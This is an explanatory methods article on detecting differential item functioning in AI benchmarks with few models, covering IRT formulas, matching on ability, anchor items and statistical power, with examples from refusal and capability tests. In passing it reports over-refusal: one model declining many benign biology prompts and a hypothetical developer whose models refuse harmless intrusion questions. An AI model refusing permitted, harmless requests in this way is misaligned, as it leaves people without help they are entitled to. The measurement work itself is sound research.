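# Testing for differential item functioning with small numbers of AI models

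## What a test for differential item functioning asks

A test item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when test takers of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of passing it. Tests for DIF come from educational measurement, where exam providers look for questions that are harder for one group of students than for equally able students in another. Researchers have begun to run the same tests on AI models, grouping the results by developer, model family or language.

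Suppose two developers have ten models each, and every model refuses 80 of the 100 harmful requests in a safety test. One of the requests is for help breaking into a company's network. Nine of the first developer's models refuse it, but only four of the second's do. Anyone who reads the equal totals as equal safety will misjudge the second developer's models on network intrusion. The tie also depends on which requests the test contains. If it had ten more like that one, the first developer's models would refuse an average of 89 out of 110, and the second's would refuse 84.

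Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, measured this sensitivity on five real benchmarks. They rescored models on the half of the items with the least DIF across model families. On four benchmarks, this reversed the order of 31% to 47% of the cross-family pairs whose scores had been within one percentage point of each other. Random subsets of the same length and make-up typically reversed 11% to 25% of such pairs. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, the two rates were about equal. The overall rankings hardly changed, so the problem concerns models with nearly equal scores.

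### Ability, impact and DIF

An item is one scored question, prompt or task. Running many models on many items produces a response matrix, a table with a row for each model and a column for each item. In the simplest case, each cell holds a 1 for a pass or a 0 for a fail. The analyst chooses what counts as a row. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, a row on agent tasks is usually a model together with its scaffold (the software that plans its steps and runs its tools), so any ability estimated from that row partly reflects the scaffold.

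Ability is the unobserved quantity that a test is meant to measure. It may be a capability, such as skill at mathematics, or a tendency, such as refusing harmful requests. On a refusal test, a refusal counts as a pass, so "high ability" means only that a model refuses often.

Two groups may have different pass rates on an item simply because their abilities differ. Psychometricians call a real difference in ability impact, and it is not DIF. Item $j$ is free of DIF between groups A and B when

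$$P(\text{pass item } j \mid \text{ability } \theta,\ \text{group A}) = P(\text{pass item } j \mid \text{ability } \theta,\ \text{group B})$$

at every ability level $\theta$. The raw pass rates do not appear in this condition, and they are a poor guide to whether it holds. In the invented example below, each developer has 20 models. Most of developer A's are in the higher of two ability bands and most of developer B's are in the lower.

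| Item | Ability band | Developer A passes | Developer B passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lower | 1 of 4 (25%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| 1 | Higher | 12 of 16 (75%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| 1 | Both | 13 of 20 (65%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| 2 | Lower | 1 of 4 (25%) | 6 of 16 (38%) |
| 2 | Higher | 8 of 16 (50%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| 2 | Both | 9 of 20 (45%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |

Item 1 has a gap of 30 percentage points and no DIF, since models in the same band pass it equally often. Item 2 has no gap at all, yet developer B's models do better on it in both bands. Their lower ability cancels the advantage in the total. (The example treats the percentages as exact. With four models in a cell, one changed answer moves the rate by 25 points.)

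Real data show the same pattern. Briggs's course tutorial, *Differential Item Functioning*, analyses a 31-item mathematics test taken by 755 female and 745 male students. Male students did better on item 8 by 7.6 percentage points, but the difference among students with similar total scores was negligible. Female students did better on item 12 by only 3.1 points, yet comparing students with similar total scores showed moderate DIF. Among AI models, *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) found no item with significant DIF between closed and open-weight models on the HarmBench safety test, although the closed models' mean score was 0.776 and the open ones' was 0.507. The study covered 81 models, so finding no significant DIF is weaker evidence that there is none than it would be with 1,500 students.

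### The one- and two-parameter formulas

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that predict each response from the test taker's ability and the item's properties. The one-parameter model, also known as the Rasch model, gives each item a difficulty $b_j$ and each test taker an ability $\theta_i$ on the same scale:

$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty passes half the time. If its ability is 1 and the difficulty is 0, its chance of passing is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%.

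The unit of this scale is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of passing, $\ln\left(p/(1-p)\right)$, where $p$ is the probability of passing. A 50% chance is 0 logits, 73% is 1 logit and 88% is 2. In the one-parameter model, the logit is ability minus difficulty.

The two-parameter model adds a discrimination $a_j$, which sets how steeply the chance of passing rises with ability:

$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

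With the same ability of 1 and difficulty of 0, an item with a discrimination of 2 gives an 88% chance of a pass, and one with a discrimination of 0.5 gives 62%. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, use this formula with a safe refusal as the pass. They add a term for how much harder a prompt is in a particular language than its difficulty in English and the language's overall difficulty would predict. This term is DIF, with languages as the groups.

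In the formulas, DIF is a difference between groups in an item's parameters. Suppose an item with a discrimination of 1 has difficulty 0 for developer A's models and 1 for developer B's. At ability 1, a model from developer A has a 73% chance of answering correctly and a model from developer B has a 50% chance. At ability 4, the chances are 98% and 95%. The DIF is 1 logit at both abilities, but the gap is 23 percentage points at ability 1 and 3 at ability 4, so a DIF size in logits means little without the models' abilities. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports DIF in both units. Relative to English, item difficulties shifted by an average of 1.14 logits on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 1.50 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Pooled over both benchmarks, the chance of a correct answer for a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty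 changed by about 22 percentage points, and by about 38 among the items with significant DIF.

When only the difficulty differs between groups, the gap in logits is the same at every ability level. This is uniform DIF. When the discrimination differs, the gap grows, shrinks or changes direction with ability, and the DIF is non-uniform. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, a review of the methods, write the gap for a given item and group as

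$$\Delta(\theta) = \delta + \gamma\theta,$$

where $\delta$ is the part that stays constant and $\gamma$ is the difference in discrimination. The DIF is uniform if $\gamma$ is zero and $\delta$ is not.

Briggs plots an example of each kind. In the uniform case, both groups have a discrimination of 1.2, and their difficulties are 0 and 0.8. Their pass chances are 50% and 28% at ability 0, and 92% and 81% at ability 2. The first group has the higher chance at every ability level. In the non-uniform case, both difficulties are 0, but the discriminations are 1.5 and 0.6. The groups have equal pass chances at ability 0, but the first group's chance is higher at ability 2 (95% versus 77%) and lower at ability −2 (5% versus 23%). The difference between the groups could average out to near zero across all ability levels, so some tests miss this kind of DIF. However, the curves may cross outside the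 range where real models lie, and Wallin and Huang point out that non-uniform DIF may favour one group throughout the range that matters.

### Matching scores and anchor items

Nobody can observe ability directly, so every DIF test needs a substitute, called the matching score, for determining which models count as equally able. It may be the total number of items passed, the total without the item under study, or an ability estimate from an IRT model. A stratum, or band, is a set of models whose matching scores are equal or close. The Mantel-Haenszel procedure compares the groups inside each stratum and pools the results. *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* (Holland and Thayer, 1986) brought this procedure to the study of what testers then often called "item bias".

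The weakness of matching is that the matching score comes from the same test. If several items favour one group, the total score favours that group too, and the procedure will pair models that are not equally able. In IRT, the equivalent problem is that the scale is undetermined. Adding 1 to the ability of every model in one group and to the difficulty of every item for that group changes no predicted response. Choosing between the two versions therefore requires an assumption, usually that certain items, called anchor items, work alike in all groups.

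Choosing an anchor item that has DIF distorts the results in a way that can't be detected from the responses. Wallin and Huang give an example with five items under the one-parameter model. The first three have no DIF, and the fourth and fifth are easier for the second group by 0.6 and 0.8 logits. If an analyst anchors on the fifth item, its DIF is assumed to be zero, and the second group's estimated mean ability rises by 0.8 logits to compensate. The first three items then appear 0.8 logits harder for that group, and the fourth appears 0.2 logits harder. This solution fits the data as well as the correct one, but it has four items with DIF instead of two and a different ability gap between the groups.

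Halpin's workshop slides, *Differential Item Functioning*, explain that testing whether item parameters are equal across groups is circular, because the test requires a common scale, and setting that scale requires assuming that some of the parameters are equal. One way out is to assume that most items are free of DIF. This would give the right answer in the five-item example, but it fails if most items favour the same group. Briggs notes that if every item is biased against one group, no score from within the test can distinguish the bias from lower ability.

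### Bias and the cause of a flag

A flag is a significant result for an item. It means that models with equal matching scores passed the item at different rates depending on their group. It does not identify the cause, and the item should not be called biased until the cause is known. An item is biased if the difference comes from something the test was not meant to measure, so for Briggs, DIF is necessary but not sufficient for item bias. In Halpin's slides, an item counts as biased as soon as the statistical test is significant. Briggs's stricter usage suits AI evaluations better because many different things can produce the same flag.

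Several things could explain why the two developers' models respond differently to the network-intrusion request in the opening example. The second developer may have trained its models on security exercises in which such requests are routine. The first may have trained its models to refuse anything that mentions intrusion, including harmless questions. The prompt may also be in a format that one developer's models handle badly. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, another chapter of the same textbook, lists formatting conventions and quirks of tokenization (the way a model splits text into pieces) among the features that a DIF item may reward. On a knowledge test, an item that leaked into one developer's training data would produce much the same result, as would a grading error. Language models often do the grading, and one of the two that graded the HarmBench responses was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which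 matters when OpenAI's models are one of the groups.

Whether the cause of a flag counts as bias depends on what the test is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure refusal of all harmful requests, a deliberate policy on intrusion is part of what it measures, and the flag is a finding about the developer. If a grader mistakes one developer's polite refusals for compliance, that is an error whatever the test is meant to measure. A flag may also arise because the matching score mixes several abilities, so that models with equal totals were not equal in the ability the item draws on.

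Zhang and colleagues partly separated the causes of DIF. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in their prompt-by-language DIF, but severe mistranslations, confirmed by native speakers, caused some of the largest individual values. A cause that explains little of the overall variation can still fully explain one flagged item, so each flagged item needs to be inspected individually.

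### How AI models differ from human examinees

The standard tests assume many examinees who each answer once and independently. AI models meet none of these assumptions, starting with the number of examinees. Briggs has 1,500 students and 31 items. The response matrices that Stanford AIMS Lab has collected often have more items than models: 8 models and 40 items for CyBench, a set of hacking challenges; 48 and 12,257 for MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test; and 134 and 500 for SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe their study of 192 models as the largest psychometric analysis of language-model safety evaluations so far. Comparisons of two developers involve far fewer models. Stewart and colleagues had 21 from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic on HarmBench. When items outnumber models, the estimates of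 item parameters become noisy, and *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) identifies discrimination as especially fragile.

Models are also less independent of one another than students are, even students from the same school. Two models from one developer may share much of their training data and safety training, and one may be a fine-tuned copy of the other. Related models tend to make the same mistakes, so 21 of them provide less information than 21 unrelated ones. Large public collections have the same problem. Zheng and Yang started with matrices of 1,823 to 5,000 models, but for their rankings they kept one model for each combination of owner and family, which left 204 to 673 per benchmark.

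Finally, an evaluator can put the same item to the same model many times, and the model, unlike a student, won't remember having seen it. With a different sampling seed (the random setting behind one generated response), the model may refuse a request that it granted before. Zhang and colleagues collected ten responses to every prompt from 61 model configurations, which were 16 base models run at different sampling settings. Collecting ten responses gives a better estimate of one model's chance of refusing, but it doesn't increase the number of models.

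## Choosing groups and items, and the smallest difference that can be detected

In the network-intrusion example, nine of one developer's ten models refused the request, compared with four of the other's ten. This gap of five models narrowly misses significance at the usual 5% level. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.057, which is the probability that a random division of the 20 models into two groups of ten would produce a split at least this unlikely. One different answer from one model could make the result significant.

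With so few models, how an analyst groups them and scores their answers can determine the result. The analyst has to make these choices before seeing any DIF results, because trying several groupings and keeping the one that flags the most items produces false alarms.

### Which models to compare

The obvious groupings are developer, access type (closed or open-weight) and model generation. Each group needs enough models, and the two groups being compared must overlap in ability. Hazard evaluations cover far fewer models than the large public collections of capability results do. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) ran 542 biology prompts ten times each on 52 models from 10 developers. Models should refuse 398 of the prompts, which concern high-risk or dual-use biology, and answer the other 144. The results include 10 Claude models and at least 16 from OpenAI, so the other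 eight developers have at most 26 between them.

Overlap in ability is a problem for all three groupings. No open-weight model refused more than 47.1% of the dangerous prompts, while eight Claude models refused over 90%, so those eight have no open-weight counterpart of equal ability. Google's Gemini 2.5 models refused about 9% to 12% and its 3.x models about 45% to 54%, so no 2.5 model matches a 3.x model in ability. Grouping by developer mixes generations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the dangerous prompts and Claude Sonnet 4 only 28.1%, so a comparison of one developer's recent models with another's older ones may find a difference due more to age than to developer.

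The analyst should also record the date of each run. When Marshall and colleagues re-ran four models weeks later, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate had risen by 28 percentage points, while GPT-5.5's had fallen by 15 points and Grok 4.20's by 12.

Stewart and colleagues required at least eight models per developer, which left only OpenAI and Anthropic. They call this a pragmatic rule and don't claim to have validated it. Zheng and Yang had far more models and could be stricter about which ones they included. They assigned models to families by a fixed match on the model's name and kept at most five checkpoints per combination of owner and family, so that one prolific uploader could not dominate. They also specified nine variations in advance, such as leaving out each family in turn, and required their main result to hold in at least three of the five benchmarks under every variation. Even a small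 study can leave out one model line at a time.

### Pass rules and uninformative items

Graded scores and repeated runs both need a cutoff. Two grading models scored the HarmBench responses on a five-point scale, and Stewart and colleagues counted a response as a pass only if both gave it a perfect score. When Marshall and colleagues counted a prompt as refused after at least seven refusals in ten runs, every model refused 10 of the 398 dangerous prompts. When they required ten refusals in ten runs, the number fell to 4.

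For small groups of models, pass or fail scoring is the safer default, ideally with a second cutoff, chosen in advance, as a check. An IRT model for graded scores must estimate a threshold for each score level, and a few dozen models provide little data for each one. The drawback is that reducing a scale to pass or fail discards information. In simulations of a ten-item questionnaire, *Simulation Study to Assess the Effect of the Number of Response Categories* (Allahyari, Jafari and Bagheri, 2016) found that going from three response categories to five raised the power to detect DIF by about 8%. *The Effect of Small Sample Size on Measurement Equivalence of Psychometric Questionnaires* found that a sample of 500 people was enough with three categories, and 300 with five or seven.

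The rule must also cover missing answers. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave seven psychological questionnaires to nine models in Chinese and English. Models from China-based providers gave no valid answer to 26.4% of items, compared with 6.8% for the others. Counting missing answers as failures could make such a gap look like DIF on many items.

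Items that nearly every model passes or fails can't show a significant difference between groups. Suppose one group has 21 models, the other has 11, and only two of the 32 models fail an item. Even if both failures are in the smaller group, which is the most uneven split, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.11. With three failures the p-value can reach 0.03, but only if all three are in the smaller group. At these group sizes, an analyst can therefore drop every item with two or fewer passes or failures. The count should pool both groups, because using each group's pass rate would select items partly on their DIF.

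It is better to apply this rule to items than to whole datasets, because a dataset with a high average can still contain a few informative items. Stewart and colleagues set aside three refusal datasets with mean pass rates of 0.92 to 0.94, and HarmBench itself lost only 2 of its 400 items. Most models answered over 98% of the benign biology prompts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%, and its refusals clustered in topics close to the dangerous ones.

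### Different models, or the same models twice

Comparing OpenAI's models with Anthropic's is an unpaired design, because each group contains different models. In a paired design, the same models answer the same items under two conditions, such as two languages or two dates. If the conditions are languages, only discordant pairs, meaning models that pass an item in one language but fail it in the other, provide evidence of a difference. McNemar's test checks whether these pairs are split between the two languages more unevenly than chance would explain.

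Pairing also removes the need to match on ability. Suppose the one-parameter model holds, every item is harder in Chinese by $s$ logits, and one item is harder by a further $\delta$. For any model,

$$\frac{P(\text{passes only in English})}{P(\text{passes only in Chinese})} = e^{s+\delta}.$$

Ability has cancelled out, so each model serves as its own match. However, McNemar's test checks whether $s+\delta$ is zero, and DIF is $\delta$ alone. The analyst therefore has to estimate $s$ from the other items and test the split of discordant pairs against the split that $s$ predicts. Suppose 60% of the discordant pairs on the other items favour English, and nine out of ten do on the item under study. The ordinary exact test gives a p-value of 0.02, and testing against 60% gives 0.06. At the 5% level, the item is significantly harder in Chinese, but the DIF is not significant. This calculation assumes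 that the language shifts every model's ability equally, which is doubtful because Shao and colleagues found that the size of the shift in questionnaire scores varied across models.

At least six discordant pairs are necessary for significance at the 5% level when the expected split is even, since six out of six gives a p-value of 0.03 and five out of five gives 0.06. The four re-run models in the biology evaluation therefore could not show a significant difference on any single item. Averaging over many items makes differences easier to detect. All nine of the questionnaire models left more items unanswered in English than in Chinese, which would happen by chance with a probability of 0.004 if the models were independent. An unpaired comparison would probably have missed this, because the models' rates of missing answers ranged from 2% to 38%.

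*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* has a paired design, in which the same 102 models on MGSM and 103 on MMLU answer in every language. It fits each language separately and describes no step that links a model's answers across languages. On average, it flags 48.3% of the tested MGSM items and 31.8% of the MMLU items relative to English. Ignoring the pairing probably does not explain these high rates. A model's answers to two translations of a question tend to agree, so an unpaired standard error is usually too large, which makes flags less likely.

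### The smallest detectable difference for one item

In an unpaired comparison, the difference between two groups in logits is the logarithm of the odds ratio, which is one group's odds of passing divided by the other's. Its standard error is approximately

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1p_1(1-p_1)}+\frac{1}{n_2p_2(1-p_2)}},$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of models and $p_1$ and $p_2$ the pass rates. When both rates are near 50%, each term is $4/n$. With 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models, the standard error is $\sqrt{4/21+4/11}$, or 0.74 logits.

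To have an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level (80% power), the true difference must be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, which is 2.1 logits, or an odds ratio of about 8. One developer's models would have to pass the item 74% of the time and the other's 26%.

Differences are harder to detect on easy items. When pass rates are near 88%, the standard error is 1.15 and the smallest detectable difference is 3.2 logits, an odds ratio of about 25. Together, the 11 Anthropic models would be expected to fail such an item only 1.3 times, so the formula also becomes unreliable. The table applies the same calculation to other group sizes.

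| Group sizes | Detectable difference at 50% pass rates (logits) | At 88% pass rates (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 8 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 16 and 10 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| 21 and 11 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| 40 and 40 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 200 and 200 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Educational testing treats a difference of 0.64 logits as large DIF. With groups of 21 and 11 models and pass rates near 50%, a test would detect a difference of that size about 14% of the time. Detecting it with 80% power would take about 154 models in each group. Low power also exaggerates the differences that are flagged, because with 21 and 11 models an estimate must exceed 1.46 logits to be significant. If an item with a true difference of 0.64 were flagged, its estimate would be more than twice the true value.

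Adding models to the larger group helps only a little. With 11 Anthropic models, the smallest detectable difference can't fall below 1.7 logits, no matter how many OpenAI models are added.

These figures are optimistic. The formula does not account for matching, which discards models in any ability band that contains models from only one developer. It assumes that models are independent, but models from the same developer are not. It also uses the 5% significance level for a single item, and correcting for hundreds of items requires a stricter level.

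### Evidence from small human samples

Simulations of human test takers give similar results. With 40 examinees in each group and items scored on several levels, two standard tests related to Mantel-Haenszel kept false alarms near 5% in most conditions, but their power was generally too low to rely on them alone. Power was higher when one group had 400 examinees. Smoothing the data before testing raised power by several percentage points, while Bayesian and randomization adjustments did not help.

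*A Machine Learning Approach to Assess Differential Item Functioning in Psychometric Questionnaires* (Ebrahimi, Bagheri and colleagues, 2021) compared ordinary logistic regression with a penalized version, which shrinks uncertain estimates towards zero. The simulations had 100 to 400 people answering five or ten items with five response categories. With five items and equal groups, a moderate penalty reached 80% power with 100 and 150 people in total, and the false-alarm rates were about 6% and 8%. The DIF was a shift of 0.8 in difficulty, or about 1.2 logits at the average discrimination of 1.5, which is close to what the formula gives for 50 people per group. Penalties do not remove the need for data, however. For a shift of 0.4 on the ten-item questionnaire, no method exceeded 59% power at any sample size, and the most powerful penalty raised the average false-alarm rate to between 7%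 and 13%.

Unequal group sizes also cause problems. In *Effect of Unequal Sample Sizes on the Power of DIF Detection*, Awuor (2008) found that Mantel-Haenszel controlled false alarms better than SIBTEST, another standard method, at every ratio of group sizes. Both methods missed moderate DIF when samples were small and one group was ten times the size of the other.

Few of these designs are as small as a comparison of AI developers. *Screening Items for Bias* used samples as small as 50 people, with 10 in the smaller group. The simulated sample sizes in *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026) start at 100. Zumbo and Witarsa's *Nonparametric IRT Methodology For Detecting DIF In Moderate-To-Small Scale Measurement* counts up to 500 examinees per group as moderate to small. *Differential item functioning (DIF) analyses of health-related quality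 of life instruments* suggests at least 200 respondents per group as a rule of thumb for logistic regression, but notes that there are no established guidelines. Simulated examinees are normally independent of one another, and 11 models from one developer may not be, so the false-alarm rates found in simulations may not apply to them.

### When to test single items, groups of items or nothing

Single-item tests can detect DIF of the size that matters in education when each group has about 150 or more reasonably independent models. With 10 to 40 models per group, they can only screen for very large differences on items of medium difficulty, and an item that isn't flagged may still have large DIF.

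For groups of that size, testing a set of items together is usually the better plan. If the estimation errors of $k$ items have an average correlation of $\rho$, the standard error of their mean DIF is the single-item standard error multiplied by

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}}.$$

HarmBench has 25 harassment items. With groups of 21 and 11 models and pass rates near 50%, the detectable mean difference over these items would be 0.4 logits if the errors were uncorrelated. A correlation of 0.1 would raise it to about 0.8, still far below the 2.1 for a single item. Averaging helps only if DIF runs in the same direction across items, because opposite effects cancel out.

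The analyst must choose the set of items before seeing the results, for example by using the benchmark's own categories. In the biology evaluation, one theme accounted for 42% to 45% of the dangerous prompts that the four most cautious Claude models answered. An analyst who chose the theme because of that share might mistake it for a weakness specific to Claude, but most of the 52 models answered every prompt in the theme. An analyst who notices a theme in the results needs to test it on new prompts or new models.

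An analyst should not test for DIF if the groups barely overlap in ability, or if only a few dozen models are available and the decision depends on showing that an item has no DIF. Very small groups also rule out a test. With three models in each group, even a perfect split gives a p-value of 0.10, so it is more useful to publish the six models' answers.

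## Matching models on ability when there are only dozens

In the network-intrusion example, every model refused exactly 80 of the 100 requests, so any model from one developer could be matched with any model from the other. Real scores vary, and among a few dozen models very few have the same score.

Thin matching treats each total score as a separate stratum. A 40-item test has 41 possible scores, so 24 models leave at least 17 strata empty, and most of the occupied ones contribute nothing. Within a stratum, the Mantel-Haenszel procedure compares developer A's passes times developer B's failures with A's failures times B's passes. Both products are zero unless the stratum contains models from both developers and at least one pass and one failure.

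Suppose each developer has 12 models, and both sets of scores follow the same bell curve with a standard deviation of 7 points. On average, both developers would have models at only three or four of the 41 possible scores. On an item that half the models pass, about two of those score groups would contain both passes and failures, and most would hold only two or three models. That is roughly as much evidence as two discordant pairs provide, and a significant result requires at least six.

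### A few wide bands

Thick matching merges neighbouring scores into wider bands. Stewart and colleagues used three bands for HarmBench. In the simulations in *"Thin" Versus "Thick" in the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure for Detecting DIF* (Allen and Donoghue, 1992), thin matching gave very poor results on tests of 5 or 10 items and tended to flag items without DIF, while the best thick methods came closer to the correct values. Which thick method worked best depended on the DIF measure, so there is no standard choice. Yesiltas and Paek compared 5 and 10 strata on items with several score levels and found 10 among the better choices, but 10 strata would put only two or three of 24 models in each.

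Wide score bands can create the appearance of DIF because models in the same band can still differ in ability. Suppose a test has 40 equally hard items, none with DIF, and one band covers scores from 22 to 32. Over many runs, developer A's models in that band would average 30 correct answers, and developer B's would average 24. A's models then have a 75% chance of passing any one item, and B's have a 60% chance. The odds are 3 and 1.5, so the odds ratio is 2, or 0.69 logits. In educational testing that counts as large DIF, but here it comes entirely from the width of the band.

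Using more bands shrinks the gap but leaves fewer models to compare. In the table below, each developer has 12 models whose abilities have a standard deviation of 1 logit, and the developers' mean abilities are 1 logit apart. Each band contains the same number of models, and the calculation assumes that the analyst knows every model's ability exactly.

| Bands | Gap left in the highest and lowest bands (logits) | Gap left in the bands between (logits) | Weaker developer's models in the highest band |
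|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | – | 12 |
| 2 | 0.37 | – | 3.7 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.03 to 0.04 | 0.9 |

Three bands remove most of the gap. Five remove little more, and they leave the highest band with less than one model from the weaker developer. For two dozen models, two or three bands are about the limit. The remaining gaps grow with the spread of the models' abilities. If the standard deviation and the distance between the means were both 2 logits, every gap in the table would double.

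Chance also affects these gaps. With three bands, the highest would contain about six models from the stronger developer and two from the weaker, and the actual gap would typically differ from 0.27 by about 0.4 logits in either direction. The standard error for a single item accounts for this variation, but the same gap affects every item, so false flags tend to occur together and favour the same developer.

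### Regression, ability estimates and outside scores

A regression can use the matching score without cutting it into bands. Logistic regression predicts the logit of passing an item from the score and the group, and the group's coefficient estimates uniform DIF. Every model contributes to the estimate, including one whose score no other model shares, but the analyst has to assume that the logit rises linearly with the score.

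Multiple-choice questions break that assumption, because even the weakest model passes a four-option question about 25% of the time by guessing. A straight line would predict a much lower pass rate. If most of the weak models come from one developer, they do better than the line predicts, and the item appears to favour them. DeMars (2010), in *Type I Error Inflation for Detecting DIF in the Presence of Impact*, describes this as one of two ways a large ability difference can produce false DIF, the other being the imperfect match between observed scores and true ability.

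An IRT ability estimate could also serve as the matching score. The analyst can fit it to every available AI model, including those outside the comparison. Stewart and colleagues fitted theirs to all 81 models, although only 32 came from OpenAI or Anthropic. If all the AI models answered the same items, the one-parameter estimate adds nothing to the matching, because it ranks them exactly as the total score does. The two-parameter estimate gives more weight to items with high discrimination, which improves the matching if the discriminations are accurate.

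With few AI models, two-parameter ability estimates may be no better for matching than plain totals. On HarmBench, the two-parameter model with a single ability predicted held-out responses worse than the one-parameter model did, with a log-loss (a measure of prediction error) of 0.470 compared with 0.330. Anyone who matches on a two-parameter estimate should therefore repeat the analysis with the plain total.

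The matching score can also come from other tests. Slides from Paragon Testing (2018) describe this practice for assessments with only one or two tasks, which have no usable total. Researchers have matched on scores in related subjects instead. DIF in the items under study can't affect such a score, but the other tests may measure a somewhat different ability. Suppose the outside score correlates 0.6 with the intended ability within each group, and the groups are one standard deviation apart on both. Models from different groups with equal outside scores would still differ in the intended ability by 0.4 standard deviations on average.

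Matching models on scores from an outside test works better for capability tests than for refusal tests. A model's mathematics score is a poor guide to how often it refuses, and the refusal datasets that Stewart and colleagues set aside were so easy that they could not separate the models. An outside test may also have DIF of its own, for instance if one developer trained its models on it.

### Whether to include the studied item

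Leaving the studied item out of its own matching score creates false DIF when the groups differ in ability, although it does keep an item with DIF from affecting the match. To see why, suppose a test has two items, each with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, and that developer A's models all have an ability of 1 and developer B's all have an ability of −1.

If the analyst matches on the other item alone, A's models pass the studied item 73% of the time and B's pass it 27% of the time, whether or not they passed the other item. The apparent DIF is 2 logits. If the analyst matches on the total of both items instead, only models with a total of 1 are informative. Each of these models passed exactly one of two equally hard items, and for both A and B, it was the studied item half the time. The apparent DIF is therefore zero, as it should be.

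The matched models in this example are still 2 logits apart in ability. Matching on total score still works because, among models with the same total, ability no longer affects which items a model passed. Wallin and Huang call the total score sufficient for ability in the one-parameter model. Including the studied item in the total doesn't hide its DIF. If the studied item is harder for B by $\delta$ logits and the other items have no DIF, the odds ratio at every total score is exactly $e^{\delta}$.

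Zwick (1989), in *When Do Item Response Function and Mantel-Haenszel Definitions of Differential Item Functioning Coincide?*, cautions that this guarantee does not extend to response models in general. The guarantee also requires thin matching, in which every score is its own stratum. Schulz (1990), in *DIF detection*, reports a comparison of four versions of Mantel-Haenszel on groups that differed in achievement. The DIF estimates averaged zero across items only when matching was thin and the total score included the studied item. With seven or fewer score bands, they did not average zero even when the total included the item. Analysts with a few dozen models have to use bands or a regression, so they should include the studied item in the total and still expect some bias when the groups differ in ability.

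### False flags from unreliable scores and unequal discrimination

Even thin matching on the total fails when items differ in discrimination, as real items do. If the two items in the example have discriminations of 2 and 0.5, then among models that passed exactly one item, 82% of A's passed the more discriminating one, compared with 18% of B's. That item appears to favour the stronger developer by 3 logits, and the other appears to favour the weaker one by the same amount, although neither has DIF.

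The effect is much smaller on longer tests, because models with equal scores are closer in ability. How close depends on the reliability $r$, the share of the variation in scores within a group that reflects real differences in ability. If the groups' mean abilities differ by $G$ logits, models with equal scores still differ by about $(1-r)G$. For an item with discrimination $a_j$ on a test whose other items have an average discrimination of $\bar a$,

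$$\text{apparent DIF} \approx (a_j-\bar a)(1-r)\,G.$$

The first factor is a difference because holding the total score fixed removes the effect of ability on an average item. If the matching score leaves out the studied item, the factor becomes $a_j$, and every item appears to favour the stronger group.

*An Analytical Evaluation of Two Common-Odds Ratios as Population Indicators of DIF* (Pommerich, Spray and Parshall, 1995) gives typical reliabilities of about 0.78 for 20 items, 0.88 for 40 and 0.94 for 80. If two groups differ in ability by 1.5 logits, an item with a discrimination of 2, on a test whose items average 1, would show false DIF of 0.33 logits at 20 items, 0.18 at 40 and 0.09 at 80. Averaging repeated runs of each model makes the scores more reliable and reduces the bias further.

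With 12 models per group, a bias of 0.33 logits hardly affects the test of a single item. The standard error is at least 0.82 logits, so the bias raises the false-alarm rate only from 5% to about 7%. With 1,000 test takers per group, the same bias would cause the item to be flagged 96% of the time. The bias does matter in small studies that test sets of items together. Averaging ten such items would reduce the standard error to 0.26 logits if their errors were uncorrelated, and the false-alarm rate would be about 25%.

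Simulations with human-sized samples fit this account. Magis and De Boeck (2014), in *Type I error inflation in DIF identification with Mantel-Haenszel*, found excess false alarms in data without any DIF when the groups differed in ability and the items differed in discrimination. Riley (2011), in *Considering Large Group Differences in Ability in DIF Analysis*, simulated 25 items of equal discrimination with 250 or 500 people per group. The Mantel-Haenszel false-alarm rate stayed at or below about 5%, even when the groups were 3 logits apart. An ability gap alone therefore causes few extra false alarms under thin matching.

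Groups can also differ in how widely their abilities vary. For example, one developer may release models of every size and another only large ones. *Effect of Unequal Variances in Proficiency Distributions on Type-I Error* (2005) simulated groups whose ability variances differed by factors of up to 4. Earlier work had found excess false flags mainly on easy items with high discrimination. This study found that, with unequal variances, high-discrimination items of any difficulty were at risk. The problem was worse with 21 items than with 41, and with 2,000 test takers than with 1,000, as the formula predicts.

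Narayanan and Swaminathan (1994), in *Performance of the Mantel-Haenszel and simultaneous item bias procedures*, simulated 1,296 conditions and, unlike some other simulations, found that the false-alarm rate of Mantel-Haenszel stayed within its nominal limits. However, when the groups differed in ability, Mantel-Haenszel was less powerful than SIBTEST, which corrects for unreliable matching scores.

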